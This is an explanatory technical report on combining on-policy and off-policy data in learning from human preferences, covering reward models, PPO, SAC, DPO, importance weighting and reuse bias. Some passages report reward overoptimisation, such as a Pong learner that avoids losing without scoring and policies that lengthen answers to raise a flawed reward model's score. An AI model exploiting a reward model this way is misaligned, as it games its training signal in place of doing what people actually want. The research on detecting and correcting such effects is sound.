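# Combining On-Policy and Off-Policy Updates to Learn from Few Human Preferences

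## What do on-policy and off-policy mean when a system learns from human preferences?

Learning from human preferences trains an AI system on comparisons. A person looks at two attempts at a task, such as two clips of a simulated robot walking or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Training then makes behaviour like the preferred attempt more likely. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score called the reward. An engineer usually writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, so their comparisons can replace the formula. Researchers use comparisons to teach robots to walk and handle objects, and chatbot developers use them under the name reinforcement learning from human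 feedback (RLHF).

Researchers call data on-policy when the current version of the learner produced it, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. The learner changes as it trains, so the current version might almost never write an answer that last week's version wrote. Reusing old data is still attractive because comparisons take human time and the learner may also need a lot of behaviour to train on, such as millions of robot movements or hundreds of thousands of written answers. Much of the work on learning from few comparisons concerns how to combine on-policy and off-policy data.

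### The training loop

A policy is the rule in training, a neural network that gives a probability to each action the learner could take in its present situation. For a robot the action is a set of motor commands. For a language model it is the next token (a word or piece of a word), or, if one prefers to count more coarsely, the whole response. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the system records the behaviour.
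2. A person compares two pieces of recorded behaviour and picks one. That judgement is a label.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from the labels to give preferred behaviour the higher score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

Then the policy acts again. Step 3 saves human time because a reward model can score any amount of behaviour that nobody has watched. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran this loop on video games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. Developers of language models often run the loop only once. They collect all the labels on answers from the starting model, fit the reward model, and leave it fixed while the policy trains.

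### Turning choices into scores

Step 3 needs a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which people make. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If behaviour A has reward $r(A)$ and behaviour B has reward $r(B)$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

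Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability is $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference between the rewards matters. For a clip of robot behaviour, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each time step, so a judgement about the whole clip is also evidence about the individual movements in it.

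An optimiser fits the reward model by adjusting the network to make the choices people made probable. Each label adds a loss of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the behaviour the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a choice the model rated unlikely changes the scores more than one it rated likely.

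The Bradley-Terry model is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that it makes preferences transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should generally prefer A to C), whereas real judgements can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters also differ from one another, which a single reward function cannot represent. The model is still the usual choice, and *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent method for preference-based reinforcement learning, fits its reward model this way. The same formula can also generate preference labels from rewards. Many experiments replace people with a simulated rater, a program or reward model that supplies the labels. One common design computes the Bradley-Terry probability from hidden rewards and then draws the choice at random with that probability.

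### Whose behaviour is it?

On-policy data are behaviour that the current policy produced. Off-policy data are everything else, including a person's demonstrations, another model's answers, and the learner's own behaviour from earlier in training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and counts replayed traces from earlier policies as off-policy.

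The terms online and offline are often confused with on-policy and off-policy. In reinforcement learning, as Zhao and colleagues explain, an offline method works from a fixed dataset, while an online method keeps gathering new experience as it trains. A robot that keeps moving, stores its movements and learns from random samples of them is online but mostly off-policy. Writers on language models use the terms less consistently. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) found no unified definition of online and offline, and noted a dispute over whether training against a fixed reward model counts as online.

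As that dispute suggests, the loop uses data twice, and the terms on-policy and off-policy don't distinguish the two uses. Steps 2 and 3 use labelled behaviour to fit the reward model, and step 4 uses behaviour, with or without labels, to improve the policy. In the common recipe for language models, step 4 is on-policy because the policy trains on answers it has just written, but the reward model that scores those answers was fitted to labels for answers from another source or an earlier stage. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the online methods they compare start from the same labelled pairs as the offline methods and have no access to a true reward.

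### Learners that need fresh data and learners that do not

How far step 4 can use old behaviour depends on the algorithm. Policy-gradient methods mostly cannot. They run the policy, estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than average (its advantage), and shift the network's parameters to make good actions likelier and bad ones less likely:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

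Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A$ is the advantage. The calculation averages over actions that the current policy would take. Another policy takes actions in different proportions, so averaging over its actions gives the wrong update direction.

The best-known method of this family is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO reuses each batch of behaviour for several passes, then discards it and collects another. The batch is slightly out of date after the first small update, so PPO multiplies each advantage by an importance weight, the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the policy took it. It also clips this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had probability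 0.10 at collection and has reached 0.12, raising it further on this batch does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. One task with a very bad result accounts for the negative sign, but repeated passes clearly need some limit on how far the policy changes.

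Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, goes much further. It trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on under the current policy. SAC stores each step in a replay buffer as four items: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation $s'$. Training draws random steps from the buffer and moves the critic towards

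$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 and $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation, which SAC estimates by asking what the *current* actor would do there. (SAC also adds a bonus for keeping actions varied, hence "soft".) Nothing in this equation requires the current actor to have chosen $a$. If a robot arm moved left a month ago and knocked over a cup, moving left from that position still knocks over the cup. The actor then shifts towards actions to which the critic gives high values.

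PPO usually also trains a value function on the current batch to make its advantage estimates less noisy. SAC differs in that its critic can learn from the whole buffer. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted this because even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps of experience when each update requires new samples.

When a system learns from human preferences, the stored values of $r$ come from the reward model at the time, so they are out of date once new labels change that model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed this for a robot learner by relabelling its entire buffer, which means recomputing the stored rewards with the newest reward model. Language models have mostly been trained on-policy instead. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the algorithms that made RLHF popular for language models use recently generated samples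 and keep no replay buffer.

### The language-model objective, and how DPO avoids the reward model

A language model enters preference training already able to write. It has read a large body of text and then trained on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers want to improve this starting model without wrecking it, so they keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

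$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities lie from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the responses come from the current policy, so maximising this with PPO requires the model to keep writing new text throughout training.

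Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both the new text and the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward function, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the reference model with each response scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$, a much weaker penalty, the better response gets over 0.9999.

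Computing $Z(x)$ for real text would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation can run backwards, from policy to reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in each and cancels. In the small example with $\beta = 1$, the two log ratios are $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$. Their difference is 1, exactly the gap between the rewards. The policy's own probabilities therefore carry all the information that the preference formula requires, and one can put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood and fit it straight to the labels:

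$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The formula is the reward-model loss with log ratios in place of rewards. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. The model generates no responses during training.

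However, the derivation describes the best policy, which a policy still in training has not reached. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO overfits more easily than PPO-based training because it constrains drift from the reference model only at the final solution, while PPO-based training penalizes drift on each response.

### A looser meaning of "on-policy"

Papers on DPO have broadened the meaning of "on-policy." In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) count a response as on-policy if it comes from either the current policy or the starting model, though they acknowledge that traditional reinforcement learning would call anything outside the current policy off-policy. In their experiments, "on-policy DPO" means DPO on pairs that the starting model generated before training began. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, likewise calls completions from its supervised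 fine-tuned model on-policy and completions from outside models off-policy. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, the off-policy test trained EuroLLM-9B on data from a different model, aya-3B.

In stricter usage, data from the starting model stop being on-policy after the first update. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, reserve "on-policy DPO" for a procedure that runs in rounds. In each round, the latest policy writes a new batch of pairs, a rater labels them, and DPO trains on that batch. They call a learner offline if all its pairs come from the starting model, which is the condition Li and Khashabi call on-policy. The looser usage suits studies of whether the source of the text matters, which compare the starting model's text with another model's. The stricter usage suits studies of whether freshness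 matters, which compare text from the current round with text from the first. A result on one of these questions settles little about the other. This report uses "on-policy" in the strict sense and notes where a study also counts the starting model's output.

### Two budgets

Learning from preferences requires both labels and samples of behaviour, and each has its own budget. The label budget is the number of human or simulated judgements available for training. The sample budget is the number of environment steps or generated responses. On a physical robot both are hard to obtain, since each step takes real time. With a language model, generating a response takes some computing and labelling takes a person's attention, so developers will often generate many responses to save one label.

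*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows how generating more text per label can reduce the number of labels needed. For each label, its online method writes 16 responses to one prompt, sends two of them to a simulated rater, and then writes 16 more to another prompt without requesting a label, for a total of 32. The offline method it is compared with writes four responses per label, two for the rater and two while the policy trains. After 20,000 labels, the online method has generated 640,000 responses and the offline method 80,000. The offline method needs more than 200,000 labels to match the performance that the online method reaches with 20,000, and by then it has generated about 800,000 responses. The online method therefore generates more text for the same number of labels, but less for the same performance.

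The same trade-off appears in robotics. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before anyone gives a label, using environment steps to make the first comparisons more informative. DPO on a stored dataset is the opposite extreme, since it uses no new samples.

### What a learner can use again

"Reusing old data" can refer to any of three practices, and they save different things.

After each round of questions, the system refits the reward model to every comparison so far, including those about behaviour the policy no longer produces, so it needs fewer new labels. The policy updates in step 4 can still be strictly on-policy, as they were in Christiano and colleagues' work.

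Off-policy algorithms such as SAC store old behaviour in a replay buffer and reuse it to update the policy, which reduces the number of new samples they need. The reward model scores the stored steps, so humans don't have to label each one, but the system must rescore them when the reward model changes.

A loss such as DPO's can train the policy directly on old labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Each stored pair is then both the record of a human choice and the text on which the policy trains. This saves on both budgets, and Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public preference datasets in this way rather than collect new ones. However, it also means that the policy trains only on text from a fixed source. When PPO trains against a reward model built from old labels, the policy still writes its own responses and gets a score for each. With DPO on a stored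 dataset, a fault that appears halfway through training is corrected only if the stored pairs happen to be relevant to it.

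## What goes wrong when old data are reused?

Old data can mislead training in three places. Behaviour from an earlier policy gives the policy update the wrong mix of actions. Labels on earlier behaviour produce a reward model that may be inaccurate about what the policy does now. And when a learner uses the same stored data both to improve its policy and to estimate how good the policy is, the estimate tends to come out too high. Curing one of these leaves the others in place. (A replay buffer also holds rewards from outdated reward models, which relabelling corrects.)

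### Correcting the mix of actions

Samples from an old policy contain actions in the wrong proportions for a policy update. Let $f(a)$ be the quantity that the update averages, such as the reward, or the advantage multiplied by a gradient. Importance weighting recovers its average under the current policy by multiplying and dividing by the old probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,f(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w(a)\,f(a)\big].$$

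The ratio $w(a) = \pi(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the same importance weight that PPO uses. The identity is exact as long as the old policy gave some probability to every action the new one might take. Language models meet this condition in theory, since they give every token a probability above zero. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear in a dataset of a hundred thousand, and reweighting the data can't make up for its absence. The theory of coverage, discussed in a later section, makes this requirement precise.

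Suppose a policy used to choose action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8, and after some training it chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The weights are $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for A and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for B. Ten old samples will typically contain two As and eight Bs. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the plain average of these samples is 0.2, the old policy's expected reward, while the weighted average is $(2 \times 3)/10 = 0.6$, the new policy's expected reward.

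However, two samples now carry 6 of the 10 units of weight, so the estimate depends heavily on how many As happened to turn up. With one A it would be 0.3, and with three it would be 0.9. There is an 11% chance that ten old samples contain no A at all. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 3^2 + 8 \times 0.5^2} = \frac{100}{20} = 5.$$

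According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the noise in a weighted estimate shrinks as if the batch held only $n_{\text{eff}}$ fresh samples. The ten old samples therefore reduce the noise about as much as five new ones would.

The loss grows quickly as the policies move apart. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that $n$ old samples are worth at most $n/e^{\text{KL}}$ new ones, where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old. In the example the divergence is 0.38, so the old samples are worth at most 6.8 new ones. At a divergence of 5, ten thousand old samples are worth at most 67 new ones.

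### Why long responses are harder

A language model can easily reach a divergence of 5, even though that sounds extreme for a choice between two actions, because a response is a long series of choices and its weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token is 1.1 times as likely as before, a 20-token response has a weight of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, and a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,800. If each token is instead 10% less likely, a 100-token response has a weight of about 0.00003. In a batch with both 100-token responses, the second contributes almost nothing.

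*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used records of 44,894 stroke patients to estimate how well a new treatment policy would do. After weighting, the effective sample size was only about 94 patients, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$.

Practical systems therefore limit the weights. Clipping caps any weight above some value, while flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Both reduce the noise but reintroduce some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. For the two As and eight Bs above, with the weights rescaled to add up to one, the effects are as follows.

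| Treatment of the weights | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimated share of A (correct: 0.60) | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Flattened to the power 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 8.3 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.4 |
| Full weights | 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 5 |

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) sets the power automatically. For each group of responses to a prompt, it picks the largest power that still leaves a chosen effective sample size. This barely changes the weights of nearly fresh batches but heavily flattens those of stale ones. The flattened weights are the exact weights for a policy partway between the old one and the new. In the table, 0.38 is the correct share of A for a policy halfway between them.

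PPO avoids the long product by weighting each token separately. This ignores how much the chance of generating the earlier tokens has changed, an error that stays small only while the policy is close to the one that generated the text. *RAPID* (2025), an algorithm for small language models that clips weights per response, generates text in batches 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as large as its training batches. Larger ratios save generation time per sample, but the policy then trains on staler text, and accuracy was lower on most of the datasets despite the weights.

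### A reward model fitted to earlier behaviour

Even if every policy update uses fresh behaviour, the rewards can be wrong, because the reward model was trained on labels of earlier policies' behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by changing only when they collected labels. On robot tasks, they normally collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained, randomly acting policy and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. In the test, they collected all comparisons at the beginning. A simulated rater labelled each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true score. Each robot task had 700 labels and five runs. Each Atari game had three runs, with 5,000 labels in the test and 5,500 in the normal procedure.

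Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked poorly. In the video game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A plausible explanation is that a beginner mostly misses the ball, so early comparisons contain plenty of evidence about losing points and very little about winning them. In their normal procedure on Atari, they discarded old labels and trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000, so that recent behaviour had enough influence.

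This was a hard test because the policy started from random behaviour, so almost everything it later did was new to the reward model, and nothing penalised it for moving far from where it began. A language model can already write when this training starts, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. Still, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as a language model trains, its responses also drift away from the reward model's training data, making the scores less accurate or easier to exploit. The survey recommends testing the policy with measures other than the reward model used to train it.

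Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on the starting model's answers might not solve the problem. Suppose that raters like longer answers up to about 300 words and dislike them beyond that. The starting model writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and the reward model is so simple that it can only fit a straight line to the effect of length. The best line for those answers slopes upwards. A million more labels in the same range would make the slope more precise, but it would still point upwards. Training the policy to raise its score then pushes its answers to 400 words and beyond, where the score keeps rising but raters like the answers less. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

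In symbols, let $\pi_1$ be the starting model, $\pi_i$ the policy after some training, and $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs that $\pi_i$ would write. Unlimited labels on the starting model's text lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_1$. The policy update needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_i$. By definition,

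$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are generally equal only before the first update. From then on, the update can point in the wrong direction however many labels there are.

The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited data would lead to the same correct scores whichever policy wrote the responses, as long as every response had some chance of appearing. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it cannot, which seems safe for a network that has to imitate a person's judgement. When labels are few, even a perfectly flexible network also has a simpler problem, because it sees few or no examples of the behaviour that matters later.

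Optimisation also magnifies rare errors in the reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, to which it gives 5. If the starting model gives that response a probability of 0.001 and $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the response ends up with a probability of about 96%. An error this rare would barely show in an accuracy test on the starting model's text. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy, not by its accuracy on the old data.

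### Reweighting the old labels

The obvious remedy is to label some new responses. Ackermann and colleagues propose one that needs no new labels: refit the reward model to the old pairs, and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[-w \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

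This is the ordinary reward-model loss with an importance weight for each pair. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so it cancels from the weight's numerator and denominator. As the number of labels grows, minimizing the reweighted loss gives an estimate that approaches $\theta^*$. But Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest possible weight, and its statistical term shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight doubles, keeping that term the same takes four times as many labels.

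Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take far too much computing. The practical method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, works in two or three stages, each of which refits the reward model and then trains the policy with PPO on 100,000 new responses. Between stages, it resets PPO's value function and makes the latest policy the reference model for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be accurate on that policy's responses.

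The main experiments used a large reward model as a simulated rater. It labelled 278,496 pairs from each starting model and later judged how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives these win rates.

| Task and model | DPO | PPO | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
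| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO, a relative of PPO) | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method did best in every row, with no extra labels. On summaries, PPO and the three-stage method each generated 300,000 responses, but the extra fitting raised the running time from 549 to 653 minutes in a timed comparison. The improvement over PPO was about 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on the chatbot task. The 28-point improvement is partly due to an unusually weak PPO run. The first row averages three runs, and the others report one each. When the small language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as rater and judge, the win rate on summaries was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4%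 with the corrected method.

It is less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. With full weights, a few pairs would have dominated, so Ackermann and colleagues limited the weights severely. They replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which keeps every weight below 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001. Since $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, no pair could count for more than about 0.2% above its unweighted value. A pair that had become a million times less likely still had a weight of 0.986. The reward model therefore trained on almost equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues compare the power of 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in a 106-token response, but the geometric mean would require a power of about 0.01.

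Their ablations also suggest this. In a single run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the three-stage improvement therefore came without refitting the reward model. Weakening PPO's KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. The ablations don't include a run that refits the reward model with all weights equal to one, which would have isolated the effect of the weights. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

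The cleanest evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used full weights here. PPO with the original reward model first improved and then got worse, as measured by the true reward, while the corrected version came close to the optimum in three stages.

The method also needs the starting model's probability for every labelled response, so it doesn't suit public datasets whose text came from unknown models. It still beat PPO in tests with smaller labelled datasets, but with few labels DPO did better than the methods that generate new text. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a corrected reward model does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

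### Matching old responses to new ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that needs no probabilities from the old policy. It trains a network on labelled old responses and unlabelled new ones. The network turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One output of the network learns to predict rewards from the old labels. A second output, the critic, learns to tell old embeddings from new ones, and the network then adjusts its embeddings to make this harder. If good old responses end up close to good new ones, the old labels can apply to both.

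A theorem motivates this design. For a reward model whose score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between responses,

$$\text{error on new responses} \;\le\; \text{error on old responses} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance stays finite when the two policies write completely different responses.

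Most of the experiments in the paper concern other changes, such as applying English labels to Korean text, but one tests the drift of a policy. Wu and Choudhury used PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 borderline requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which a model should either answer or refuse. After each of 20 passes, the policy wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those responses. Over three runs, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the result on held-out prompts was better. DIAL required about 4,500 extra generated responses but no extra labels. Wu and Choudhury also lowered the learning rate in steps during the DIAL runs, but they report that the same schedule did not help the baseline.

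Matching can go wrong, as in Wu and Choudhury's example of a task where the right answer is the odd one out. If that answer is always a vegetable among fruits in the old labelled data and a fruit among vegetables in the new data, the network can match the old fruits with the new vegetables, or it can match fruits with fruits and learn the rule "not fruit", which is always wrong on the new data. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the distance between the responses themselves, while training reduces the distance between their embeddings. Importance weighting avoids this ambiguity, but it can only use responses that the old policy wrote.

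Another design, R2M from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), feeds the current policy's internal activations into the reward model so that the scores can adjust as the policy changes.

Some rewards stay reliable without such correction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model to judge answers and took its probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 answers per run from a changing policy, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. The questions had an answer key, so the judge had a much narrower task than predicting which of two summaries a person would like. The damage drift does to a reward evidently depends on what the reward has to measure.

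### Choosing and judging a policy with the same data

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average only if the policy was chosen without using the stored samples. In training, the learner adjusts the policy until it looks good on the stored data, then uses the same data to judge it. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error reuse bias. They studied reinforcement learning in general, and their experiments used known rewards rather than human preferences.

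A small example in the spirit of their proofs shows how large the overestimate can be. There are 100 actions, some of which give a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The old policy chose among them uniformly at random and left ten samples, all different, of which one had a reward of 1. The policy that looks best on these data always takes that action. The action's weight is $1/0.01 = 100$, so the policy's estimated reward is $(100 \times 1)/10 = 10$. Its true reward is 1, the most any policy can get. The estimate is ten times too high because the learner put all its probability on an action that happened to be in the buffer.

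Ying and colleagues prove that if a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated return on its buffer, that estimate is on average at least as high as the true return. After a single small gradient step, the estimate is on average strictly higher than the true return, as long as different buffers would have given different gradients. They also construct environments in which the estimate is arbitrarily large and the true return arbitrarily small.

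To measure the bias, they trained policies in small grid worlds from a fixed buffer of 30 recorded attempts and repeated each experiment 50 times. On a 5×5 grid, the estimated return was 57% higher than the true return. It was about three times the true return on an 8×8 grid and about twenty times on a 16×16 grid. A buffer of 50 attempts reduced these overestimates only somewhat. Rescaling the weights to sum to one lowered the 16×16 estimate to nearly seven times the true return.

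Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, the average of $|1 - w|$ over the buffer, which discourages the policy from moving far from the old one on the recorded attempts. With the penalty, the estimate exceeded the true return by 19% on the 5×5 grid and 43% on the 16×16 grid. They also added a per-action version to SAC on five simulated robot tasks. Average scores rose by 1% to 6% on four tasks and were already at the maximum on the fifth. Each gain was smaller than the spread between runs, so the evidence that the penalty makes estimates more accurate is much stronger than the evidence that it improves robot performance.

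A larger buffer does not always reduce the error. Ying and colleagues give a bound on the error that does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, and an example in which the error stays at 1 for any finite buffer. The example needs a policy that can single out each stored action and give it zero probability. For a limited set of possible policies, they prove in their appendix a bound that does shrink as the buffer grows. Real neural networks lie somewhere between these two cases.

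The same dependence can arise with preference labels. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues assumes that the current policy is independent of the labelled pairs. But the policy was trained against a reward model fitted to those pairs, and its probabilities then determine each pair's weight in the next fit. No experiment in either paper measures how much bias this adds. A check requires comparisons not used in training. To show how well the reward model does on current behaviour, those comparisons must also come from newly generated responses, so the check uses some of both budgets.

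## How can a single policy update use both new and old data?

A policy update can average a gradient from new behaviour with one from stored behaviour, reuse recent batches in PPO with importance weights, or fit the policy to a target that doesn't depend on which policy produced the behaviour. These methods save samples or training time. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks with given rewards, such as a formula for how fast a simulated robot runs or an answer key for maths problems. Such experiments test how well an update works with old behaviour, but not what happens when a reward model is wrong about new behaviour.

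### Averaging two gradients

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017), in *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, took a weighted sum of the two gradients:

$$g = (1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] \;+\; \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{buffer}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q(s,a)]\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, computed on fresh behaviour with estimated advantages $\hat A$. The second part takes situations $s$ from a replay buffer and uses the critic $Q$ to estimate how the current policy should change its actions there. It needs no importance weight, because the actions it averages over come from the current policy. At $\nu = 0$ only the policy gradient remains, so the method is on-policy, like PPO. At $\nu = 1$ the policy learns entirely through the critic, as in SAC.

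An intermediate value of $\nu$ can give a lower error than either extreme. Suppose a parameter should change by 10 units. The on-policy estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 2, so its mean squared error is 4. The critic's estimate has no noise but is always 14, so its squared error is 16. At $\nu = 0.2$, the mixture has a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so its mean squared error is $0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2$, which is lower than that of the on-policy estimate even though the critic's estimate is much worse on its own.

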